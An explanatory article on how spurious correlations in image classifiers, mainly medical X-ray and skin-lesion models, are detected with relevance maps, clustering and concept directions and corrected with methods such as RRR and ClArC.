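# Combining detection and mitigation of spurious correlations in machine learning models

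## What spurious correlations are and what detection and mitigation each do

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but cannot be expected to hold where the model is used. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels on a set of examples, such as photographs, but nothing in the procedure specifies which part of a photograph the label refers to. In a standard example, photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can separate the two fairly well by the colour of the ground. A classifier that does this will mistake a cow in the desert for a camel. Detection means finding out that a model relies on such a feature, and on which inputs. Mitigation means changing the data, the training or the model so that the model relies on the feature less. Pahde,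 Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, observe that most research addresses only one of the two, although a developer with a faulty model needs both.

### Hospitals in the X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The images came from three American hospital systems, and the share labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so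 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

The hospital is easy to identify from the image. A second network, trained to name the hospital instead of the disease, was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Its attribution maps, which score each part of the image by its contribution to the output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. But the network didn't need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. Later accounts often confuse the hospital network with the pneumonia network. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write that pneumonia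 models rely on the metal tokens, but the maps came from the hospital network and cannot show what the pneumonia network used.

Better evidence about the pneumonia network comes from an experiment on its training data. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. Making the hospital a stronger predictor of pneumonia, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, raised the score at those hospitals to 0.899 but lowered it in Indiana to 0.641.

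Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture and face grew tense as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Von Osten did not know he was giving cues. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst found what Hans relied on by changing one condition and holding the others fixed, and researchers establish what a model uses in the same way.

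### In the data, in the model, in the prediction

A *core feature* determines the label for the intended task wherever the model is deployed; for pneumonia, that is the state of the lungs. A *spurious feature* correlates with the label in the training data, but that correlation can't be expected to hold where the model is deployed. A *shortcut* is a spurious feature that a trained model uses to make predictions. *Reliance* on a feature is how much the model's output changes when only that feature changes.

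Researchers do not agree on one definition of a spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one class and so cannot determine the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a spurious feature may accompany the label in every training example. It instead calls a correlation spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds appear more often near water) from those created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

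Reliance has a cost that one can write down. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) does so for squared error. Let $h$ be the model's prediction, $y$ the true value, and $\bar h$ the prediction averaged over the spurious feature while the core feature stays fixed. Then, under the conditions of use,

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

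The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. Suppose that for the same lungs, the output is 0.9 with a hospital marker and 0.5 without it, and half the images have the marker. Then $\bar h$ is 0.7, every prediction is 0.2 away from it, and reliance on the marker adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the error. The equation holds only if, where the model is used, the spurious feature carries no information about $y$ beyond what the core feature gives. If it does, removing it can also reduce accuracy.

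A correlation in the data, a feature that the model encodes and a feature that the model relies on are different things, and each needs its own evidence. Counting is enough to show a correlation in the data, such as pneumonia being nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images. Showing that a model encodes a feature requires looking inside it. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. If a small classifier (a probe) can predict the hospital from the activations, the network encodes the hospital, but its output may not depend on that information. To show reliance, one has to show that the output changes when the hospital information changes.

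Probes also don't always show which feature they have picked up. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), researchers attached probes to successive blocks of MedCLIP, a model for medical images, and compared X-rays from different machines. For an enlarged heart, the probes' confidence spiked between blocks 4 and 6 and again at block 13, a pattern that resembles a shortcut spread over the whole image. But the X-rays from one type of machine also have an "R" in the corner, which could itself be a shortcut.

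Masking comes closer to testing what a model relies on. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) covered parts of the chest X-rays in PadChest, a public dataset. Models trained and tested on images with a box over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image contains information about the label. Models trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. This second result reflects what the models use, but it does not yet prove a shortcut, because some legitimate evidence lies outside the masked area. For example, fluid around the lungs may stay visible when the mask follows their outline.

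### When a pacemaker is spurious

A watermark is clearly spurious, but a pacemaker is harder to classify. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which radiologists diagnose by comparing the heart's greatest width with the chest's. Pahde and colleagues note that in CheXpert, another public X-ray collection, pacemakers are more common among patients with cardiomegaly than among healthy ones. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a close tie between pacemaker and diagnosis in both networks it examined. The pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, but people receive one because something is wrong with their heart, and the link may well hold at other hospitals.

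*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) distinguishes correlations that hold across populations, such as the one between age and pneumonia, from those that do not necessarily hold. The first kind may be informative, and the study is concerned only with the second. By that rule, the pacemaker could be a reasonable clue on a general ward. In a clinic that follows up pacemaker patients, everyone has one, so it does not help identify who is ill. In a screening programme for people with no known heart disease, hardly anyone has one, so a model that relies on it will miss the patients the programme is meant to find. If the task is to measure the heart rather than predict who is ill, the pacemaker is irrelevant in all of these settings.

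Zech and colleagues raise a similar case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model meant to detect the condition may learn to find the tube instead. The model might do well at many hospitals, since they all use tubes, and still fail on untreated patients in an emergency department. Its performance therefore also depends on when in a patient's treatment it is used, and a test at another hospital does not always reveal the problem.

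*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews published research and finds four grounds for calling a correlation spurious: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the correlation fails on new data, a human would not use the feature, or using it causes social or ethical harm. A feature such as a pacemaker can be spurious on one ground but not on another. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) also distinguishes by degree, calling a spurious feature harmful only when it triggers the class by itself, as when an image classifier labels bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". Researchers cannot make these judgments from the data alone; they also need to know what the model is for.

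### Counting by groups

A *group* is the set of examples that share both a class label and a value of the spurious feature. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background, water or land, correlates with the class. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 of these pictures using only the background.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
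|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The model gets 950 of 1,000 pictures right, an average accuracy of 95%. The mean of the four group accuracies is 50%, and the *worst-group accuracy*, measured on the group where the model does worst, is 0%. The average accuracy depends on the mix of pictures. It would fall to 50% with 250 pictures in each group, and to 5% if the proportions were reversed. The two small groups, where the birds are not on their usual backgrounds, are called the *minority groups*.

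CelebA and ISIC2019 appear almost as often. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A common task is to recognise blond hair, which in this collection is correlated with being a woman, so blond men form a minority group. ISIC2019 is a collection of skin lesion images for detecting melanoma. Colourful band-aids appear mostly near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markers mostly near malignant ones. A model that treats a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign can miss a cancer.

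### Why the fault survives training and validation

Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) minimises the average loss over the training data, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong an output is. For a model $f$, inputs $x$, labels $y$ and groups $g$, Ye and colleagues set this average beside the loss on the worst group:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{wg}} = \max_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

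Standard training lowers the first quantity without computing the second. Once the bird model uses the background to classify birds, nearly all the improvement it can still make is on 50 pictures, and a large network can memorise those individually without learning what a waterbird looks like.

The model could label all 1,000 pictures correctly from the bird alone, yet it learns the background first. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*: when several features predict the label, neural networks tend to learn the one that is easiest to fit, such as a texture or a colour cast, and neglect more complex ones. The spurious feature may also predict the label better than the core feature if the core feature is noisier in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also describes cases where models relied on the spurious feature although it was no easier to learn,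 so simplicity bias is probably not the full explanation.

Developers normally catch a bad model with a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples that they hold out of training and use to compare models. This catches memorising but not a shortcut, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source and contain the same correlation. Suppose one bird model gets 99% of the majority pictures and 60% of the minority pictures right, and another gets 96% right in every group. On a validation set with the 95-to-5 mix above, the first scores 97.05% and the second 96%, so the developer keeps the first.

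The pneumonia team followed standard practice and stopped training when the score on held-out images ceased to improve, but their model still scored lower on the Indiana images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models with high scores on held-out X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. Models trained on a second dataset also showed a large drop, although the researchers had expected fewer problems with it because its images all came from a single region.

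Group labels on the validation set would expose the difference, but the minority groups may be too small to measure. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, built test cases for scarce medical data with 1,000 images. A minority group made up 1% of these, with 8 images for training and 2 for validation, so validation accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

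### What detection can produce and what mitigation can change

The output of detection limits which mitigation methods are possible. The simplest output is a label on each example (band-aid or no band-aid), which together with the class label gives the groups. A mask marks where the feature lies in the input, which works for a ruler but not for a slight shift in brightness over the whole image. A *concept direction* is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents the feature. For an input with activations $a$ and a direction $v$, the dot product $v^{\top}a$ scores how strongly the feature is present. Pahde and colleagues rank images by this score so that a person can first check the images most likely to contain the feature.

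Detection can also produce counterexamples in the form of *counterfactuals*, which are inputs changed as little as possible to flip the model's prediction. In Delzer and Bender's example, a smile classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when a watermark in the corner becomes more opaque, though the mouth is unchanged. The altered picture is evidence that the model relies on the watermark, and with its correct label it can also serve as a new training example.

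Mitigation can change the data by removing, rebalancing or adding examples. It can change the loss by penalising sensitivity to the spurious feature or by giving more weight to the group on which the model does worst. It can also adjust some of the trained weights, such as those of the last layer, or leave the weights unchanged and remove the concept direction from the activations while the model runs. Retraining on changed data requires the full training set and can take a lot of computation, so Pahde and colleagues prefer lighter interventions in a cycle of repeated checks. These interventions risk *collateral damage*, the loss of valid features along with the spurious one. In a melanoma classifier, for example, the colour patterns that indicate a lesion may share their internal representation with natural variation in skin tone.

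Researchers differ on how to connect detection with mitigation. Some hold that a person should first identify the spurious feature using explanations of the model, then correct for it and examine the model again. Others correct the model without identifying the feature, for instance by giving more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. Others generate counterexample images and use them both to reveal the spurious correlation and to train the model not to rely on it. Still others, notably in work on language models, look for the unwanted feature in the model's internal representations and edit it there.

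## How explanations of a model reveal a shortcut that can be named

The view that a person should identify a shortcut before correcting it comes chiefly from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University in Berlin, where Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek, Frederik Pahde, Maximilian Dreyer and Christopher Anders have worked on explaining neural networks. Pahde and colleagues point out that when a medical model treats a few images differently from the rest, it may have learned a shortcut or it may be using valid but rare clinical evidence. Someone with medical knowledge has to see the feature to decide which. Their correction methods also require labels for the images that contain the feature, and one requires the feature's position. Detection therefore has to find a feature in the trained model that an expert recognises, then label the whole dataset for that feature.

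### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

An image classifier computes a score for each class, say 6 for "horse". Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides this score among the pixels. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explain, the method starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. A unit $j$ that has received relevance $R_j$ passes it down to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Unit $i$ in the layer below collects

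$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. The fractions for each $j$ sum to one, so relevance neither appears nor disappears on the way down. The scores of the pixels $p$ add up to the model's output: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

Suppose the score of 6 comes from two hidden units that contributed 4 and 2. The first received 3 from an image patch containing a copyright tag and 1 from the patch containing the horse, and the second received 1 from each. The tag's relevance is then $4 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 4$, and the horse's is 2. Because relevance is conserved, it can be meaningfully summed over a region, so the tag accounts for two thirds of the score.

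When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule's denominator comes close to zero and the shares become enormous. One variant of the rule therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, and another favours positive contributions. The map depends partly on which variant the researcher picks for each layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) also cites work in which a manipulated model produced arbitrary attribution maps while its predictions stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to check a map by changing the feature itself.

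Lapuschkin's group found such a shortcut in a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was very accurate on horses, but the pixels most relevant to its "horse" predictions were concentrated in the lower left corner, on a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The predictions of a neural network fine-tuned on the same benchmark hardly changed when the tag was missing.

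### Sorting thousands of maps

Each map explains one image. A model may use the tag in images that have one and the horse in the rest, so a person could look at many maps that highlight the horse before finding one that highlights the tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of many individual maps.

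The researcher first computes the maps for all images of one class and shrinks them to a common size. Mixing the classes would be a mistake, because the clusters might then just reproduce the classes. Each map $h_i$ becomes a node in a graph, with edges to the maps most similar to it. Delzer and Bender give a common choice for the weight of an edge,

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

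in which $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. The weights form a matrix $S$, and the sums of its rows form a diagonal matrix $D$. The next step is to compute the graph Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}S$, and its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every map a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means can group.

The eigenvalues of the Laplacian $L$ indicate how many groups the maps form. For example, if two maps focus on the tag, two focus on the horse, and only maps of the same kind are linked, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. There is one zero for each group, and the eigenvectors for these zeros have the same value for every map within a group. Real groups have some links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and researchers estimate the number of groups from the first large jump in the sequence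 (the eigengap).

For the horse pictures, the analysis gave four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The tag probably formed two clusters because resizing the maps to the same size puts it in different places. The algorithm does not identify which clusters are faults. The tag is easy to recognize as a fault, but whether hurdles are acceptable evidence for a horse depends on what the classifier is for.

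The neural network also relied on a shortcut, partly using image padding to classify aeroplanes. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The aeroplane class stood out for its large eigengaps, and one of its clusters focused on this padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed the problem when they previously inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand.

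Comparing eigenvalues by eye is not feasible with hundreds of classes, so Anders and colleagues rank the classes automatically by how well their clusters separate. They use Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and average the result over several ways of clustering each class. A person then inspects the highest-ranked classes first. A high rank means only that the model treats some images of the class very differently from others.

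### Why a hidden layer shows more

Clustering maps of the input works best when the feature is always in about the same place. But a ruler beside a skin lesion can lie anywhere and at any angle. Two maps with rulers in opposite corners have no highlighted pixels in common, so their similarity is close to zero, even though the model used the same feature in both images.

LRP works back through every layer to the pixels, so it also gives the relevance of hidden units. A hidden layer of an image network consists of channels, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Keeping only each channel's highest relevance across all positions turns an image into a list with one number per channel. Both ruler images then have high numbers for the channels that respond to rulers, so their lists are close together. The same step separates features that overlap in the image. Delzer and Bender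 give the example of a background texture and a colour cast, which cover the same pixels but can occupy different channels.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two approaches on a ResNet50, a common image network, that they had trained on the ISIC2019 skin images. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to a fifth of the melanoma images. Clustering the input maps isolated the images with the circle but left those with rulers scattered. Clustering the relevance after the third of the network's four blocks isolated both. But a person can't read a hidden layer's relevance as a picture, so they have to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

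### Searching the units

The relevance of $m$ channels for $n$ images forms a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. When applied to a hidden layer, SpRAy compares the rows to find images that the model treats alike. Comparing the columns instead shows which channels the model uses alike, and a channel that differs from the others may represent a spurious feature.

Researchers use concept relevance propagation to find out what a channel represents. This method runs the backward pass of LRP but lets relevance flow only through the chosen channel, so the map shows which pixels contributed through that channel. They combine it with relevance maximisation, which picks the images where the channel mattered most for the prediction. Images with the highest activation would be less informative, because a channel can respond strongly to a feature without affecting the class score.

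*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) applied this to models that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead "L" next to the hand to mark the side of the body. The images are scaled so that all hands are a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a younger child's hand, and a model can estimate age from the letter's size. Concept relevance propagation revealed channels focused on the "L", but SpRAy showed no corresponding cluster, probably because the letter's relative size changes gradually with age and the images therefore do not fall into separate groups.

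Another method, DORA, compares channels without using the dataset. It generates images that strongly activate one channel, records how the other channels respond to them, and treats channels with similar responses as related. In the melanoma model, DORA singled out channels for rulers and white hair, while comparing channels by relevance singled out those for rulers and a bluish tint.

### What each search found in four medical datasets

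Pahde and colleagues tried these searches on the skin images, chest X-rays from CheXpert, HyperKvasir (10,662 images from inside the digestive tract) and PTB-XL (21,837 electrocardiograms, or ECGs). Besides the features already in the data, they added an artificial one to a single class of each dataset. They added the black circle to skin images, a timestamp to 10% of the HyperKvasir images with disease, extra brightness to 10% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart, and static noise to one ECG channel for 50% of the patients with a thickened heart muscle.

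They also used prototypes, a method that fits several overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the relevance of a class and takes the centre of each as a typical strategy. It can therefore find both common and rare strategies.

| Feature | Clustering images | Comparing channels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle (inserted) | separate clusters | separate channels | found |
| Insertion tube | group, but not an outlier | group of channels | found |
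| Timestamp (inserted) | separate cluster | group of channels | found |
| Pacemaker | separate cluster | separate channels | no clear prototype |
| Brightness (inserted) | separate cluster | missed | found |
| Static noise (inserted) | group, but not an outlier | separate channels | found |

These results come from convolutional networks, a type that includes ResNet50. In the skin images, clustering in the hidden layer also isolated rulers, band-aids, skin markers and reflections.

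Searching for outliers works poorly for the static noise because half the patients in the affected class had it, which made it ordinary for that class. One prototype covered exactly half of the class's test examples and clearly focused on the noise. The prototypes also pointed to channels connected with brightness, but the images representing those channels did not look conspicuously bright, so a person reviewing the channels would probably have missed them. The pacemaker had no prototype of its own but appeared in several, and one channel that seemed to respond to it was important in most of them.

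Pahde and colleagues conclude that, with the right method, they detected every feature they considered. Their results for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are less encouraging. One transformer's score fell from 93% on clean HyperKvasir images to 42% when every test image carried the timestamp, so it plainly relied on the timestamp, yet none of its prototypes focused mainly on it. The researchers also already knew about the features they had inserted, so this is a weaker test than searching for something nobody suspects.

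### From flagged images to a direction

A cluster or a suspicious channel provides a first set of images with the feature. A single channel often represents the feature poorly, because several channels may respond to the same feature and one channel may respond to several unrelated ones. The Berlin researchers therefore compute a concept direction, which combines all the channels of a layer.

The original method trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of images with the feature from those of images without it. Usually this is a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The direction is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The newer "pattern" method uses the covariance between the activations $a$ and a label $t$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not:

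$$h_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

For a label with two values, this is the mean activation of images with the feature minus the mean activation of images without it. Anders and colleagues had already used this difference for a simple case in which the feature adds a fixed amount to the input.

The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose a band-aid raises the first of two channels by 1. Skin tone, with a value $d$ that varies from patient to patient, affects both channels equally, so the activations are

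$$a = (t + d,\; d).$$

A classifier can cancel out skin tone by subtracting the second channel from the first, which leaves exactly $t$, so its weight vector points along $(1,-1)$. But adding a band-aid to an image changes the activations by $(1,0)$, so the classifier's direction is 45 degrees off. If skin tone is unrelated to the presence of a band-aid, the covariance gives the correct direction, $(1,0)$.

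Yet the classifier is better at identifying images with band-aids. Its score equals $t$, whereas the score along the pattern direction is $t+d$, so a large difference in skin tone can outweigh the band-aid. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the SVM direction for finding images and the pattern direction for correcting the model, because moving along $(1,-1)$ would also change the channel that represents only skin tone.

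The pattern direction is also inaccurate if something else correlates with the feature. In ISIC2019, a difference of means over all the images would mix the band-aid with the appearance of the benign lesions it usually accompanies. Delzer and Bender advise computing either kind of direction from images of a single class. This helps only if the class has enough images with and without the feature.

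### Finding more images with the feature

Pahde and colleagues use the score $h^{\top}a$, where $h$ is the direction and $a$ is the activations, to find images with missing labels. They compute the direction from the first flagged images and use the score to rank the images that have no label for the feature. A person corrects the labels of the top-ranked images, and the researchers recompute the direction, repeating these steps until the labels stop changing. Among the high-scoring images, they found unlabeled rulers in ISIC2019 and unlabeled pacemakers in CheXpert. A variant of the score replaces activations with relevance for a particular class, which helps when a feature is spurious for one class and valid for another.

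They compared how well SVM directions and the best single channel, chosen on validation data, rank images. The table gives the average precision on test images for the tenth convolutional layer of VGG16, another common image network. To compute it, one goes down the ranking, notes at each image with the feature what share of the images so far have it, and averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

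| Feature | Direction | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Timestamp | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Pacemaker | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The band-aid channel has a high AUC of 0.94, but when few images have a band-aid, ranking even a small share of the others too high is enough to fill the top of the list with false alarms. Most of the images a person then checks have no band-aid. Directions avoid much of this wasted checking, though not in every case. In the last block of ResNet50, the best channel for pacemakers reached 0.95 and the direction only 0.77. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the timestamp scored 0.83 with a single channel and 0.43 with a direction.

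The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice between a channel and a direction. For pacemakers in VGG16, the direction's average precision was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. For brightness, it was at least 0.97 in every layer the researchers tried. No layer is guaranteed to separate a feature with a straight boundary, and choosing the best one requires some validation images with reliable labels. The researchers computed these directions using existing labels for each feature, so the figures do not measure how well the loop works when it starts from a few flagged images.

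### Locating the feature in the image

The same direction can show where the feature lies in an image. The score $h^{\top}a$ is a sum with one term per channel, so one can treat each term as that channel's relevance and run LRP from there down to the pixels. The resulting map explains the band-aid score instead of the melanoma score. An automatic brightness threshold turns the map into a mask.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on the inserted timestamp and black circle, whose positions they knew. With directions from the third block of ResNet50, 74% of the relevance for the timestamp fell within the correct area. The overlap between the mask and the correct area, divided by the total area covered by either, reached 0.65 for the timestamp but no more than 0.16 for the circle. The models had responded only to the circle's border, whereas the correct mask covered the whole dark area. A direction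 can therefore represent what the model uses and still give a mask that omits most of what a person would call the feature.

A layer that is good for finding images that contain a feature may be poor for locating the feature within them. In VGG16, the timestamp direction from the fourth convolutional layer had the highest average precision, 0.85, but only 18% of its relevance lay on the timestamp. The direction from the tenth layer had a lower average precision, 0.74, but 53% of its relevance lay on the timestamp. The researchers considered the available backward-pass methods unreliable for vision transformers, so they instead divided each image into patches of similar pixels and estimated how much each patch contributed to the score. The resulting mask can follow the feature only as closely as the patches do.

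## Correcting a named shortcut and examining the model again

After a person has named the spurious feature, the Berlin group corrects the model and then searches it again, because the corrected model may still rely on that feature or on another one. Pahde and colleagues introduced this loop in 2023 under the name Reveal to Revise. It starts from a trained model and its training data:

1. Search the model for suspicious behaviour, either by clustering attribution maps or by inspecting channels. If nothing suspicious turns up, stop.
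2. Label the images that contain the feature and compute its concept direction. If the feature has a definite place in the image, use the direction to produce a mask.
3. Correct the model with the masks or the direction.
4. Measure accuracy on ordinary test images and on test images with the feature added, and measure how much the model still uses the feature.
5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

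For step 3, the group fine-tunes the trained model for a few passes over the data or changes its activations while it runs.

### Penalising gradients inside a mask

"Right for the right reasons" (RRR), which Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, adds a penalty to the usual loss during fine-tuning:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\circ M(x)\rVert^2.$$

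The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each pixel. The mask $M(x)$ is 1 on the spurious feature and 0 elsewhere. The operator $\circ$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so the penalty includes only gradients on the feature. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Gradients of deep networks vary a lot from image to image, so Pahde and colleagues replaced this penalty with a more stable one. It uses the gradient of the output for the predicted class, $f_p$, and measures how closely its pattern matches the mask:

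$$\frac{|\nabla_x f_p(x)|\cdot M(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x f_p(x)\rVert\,\lVert M(x)\rVert}.$$

A two-pixel image might have one pixel on the lesion with a gradient of 2 and one on a band-aid with a gradient of 3. The original penalty is $3^2 = 9$ and the new one is $3/\sqrt{13}$, about 0.83. Halving both gradients would cut the original penalty to 2.25 but leave the new one unchanged. To lower the new penalty, the model has to become less sensitive to the band-aid relative to the lesion.

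In the 2023 experiments on the ISIC2019 skin images, RRR lowered the share of relevance on band-aids in a VGG-16 network from 45.5% to 14.3%. The researchers also tested the network's predictions on images with band-aids pasted in from other test images. They measured F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. RRR raised F1 from 59.7% to 64.2% on the images with pasted band-aids but lowered it from 73.9% to 71.8% on the original test.

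The gain in F1 is much smaller than the drop in relevance, but F1 and relevance measure different things.

The relevance score uses masks from the same automatic method that produced the masks for RRR's penalty, so RRR lowers almost exactly what the score measures. The poisoned test is better evidence of whether a model relies on band-aids, but a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion and lower the test score even of a model that ignores band-aids.

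The text "Clever Hans", which the researchers had inserted into 10% of the melanoma training images, was harder to correct for. The uncorrected VGG-16 had an F1 of 79.0% on the original test set and 7.7% when every test image carried the text. RRR cut the relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, but F1 on the test images with the text rose to only 39.2%. None of the other corrections they tried raised it above 12.5%. Pahde and colleagues had fine-tuned only the last layers, and they conclude that the text was too strong a signal for those layers to learn another strategy. The result also depended on the network. In a ResNet-18, RRR raised F1 on the images with the text from 39.0% to 70.4%.

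### Three rounds on one model

Pahde and colleagues then used RRR to correct the VGG-16 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn. They kept the earlier penalties in the loss so that the model would not relearn earlier shortcuts. The table gives the share of relevance on each feature and the F1 on the original test set after each round.

| Corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler | Original F1 |
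|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 73.9% |
| Skin marker | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 73.8% |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 73.9% |
| All three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 74.0% |

Correcting for skin markers also reduced the relevance of band-aids by ten points, probably because the network represents the two with overlapping features. After the first round, clustering still showed a separate group of images with band-aids. This group disappeared after the second round, which corrected for band-aids.

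Predictions improved only modestly. Between the first row and the last, F1 on the poisoned tests rose from 61.3% to 62.0% for skin markers, from 59.7% to 63.4% for band-aids and from 60.5% to 64.0% for rulers. The researchers had identified all three features before the first round, so the experiment shows that successive corrections can coexist but doesn't show that each round uncovers something new. They saw no new shortcuts emerge, but warn that some could if a developer has to retrain more of the network to correct a strong shortcut.

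### Moving the activations

The Class Artifact Compensation framework (ClArC) of Anders and colleagues works on a hidden layer and needs no mask, only a label for whether each image contains the feature. Its projective version, P-ClArC, removes the concept direction while the model runs. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $\bar z$ is the mean activation of images without the feature, the layer's activations $a$ become

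$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a-\bar z).$$

This gives every image the same score along $v$, namely the average score of images without the feature. The weights do not change.

P-ClArC can remove other information along with the shortcut, as in the earlier example with activations $(t+d,\,d)$ for a band-aid $t$ and skin tone $d$. Suppose skin tone averages zero, so $\bar z=(0,0)$, and the direction is correct, $v=(1,0)$. For a patient with $d=0.5$, the activations are $(1.5,\,0.5)$ with a band-aid and $(0.5,\,0.5)$ without one. P-ClArC turns both into $(0,\,0.5)$. The output can no longer depend on the band-aid, but the first channel has also lost its information about skin tone, even in the image without a band-aid.

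Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) moves the activations the other way. During fine-tuning, it raises every image's score along the direction to the average for images with the feature. In the example, the activations for the patient without a band-aid become $(1,\,0.5)$. The later layers now receive a band-aid signal for every training image, so that signal no longer helps distinguish a harmless mole from a melanoma, and the layers have to use other evidence. After fine-tuning, the model runs on its unmodified activations.

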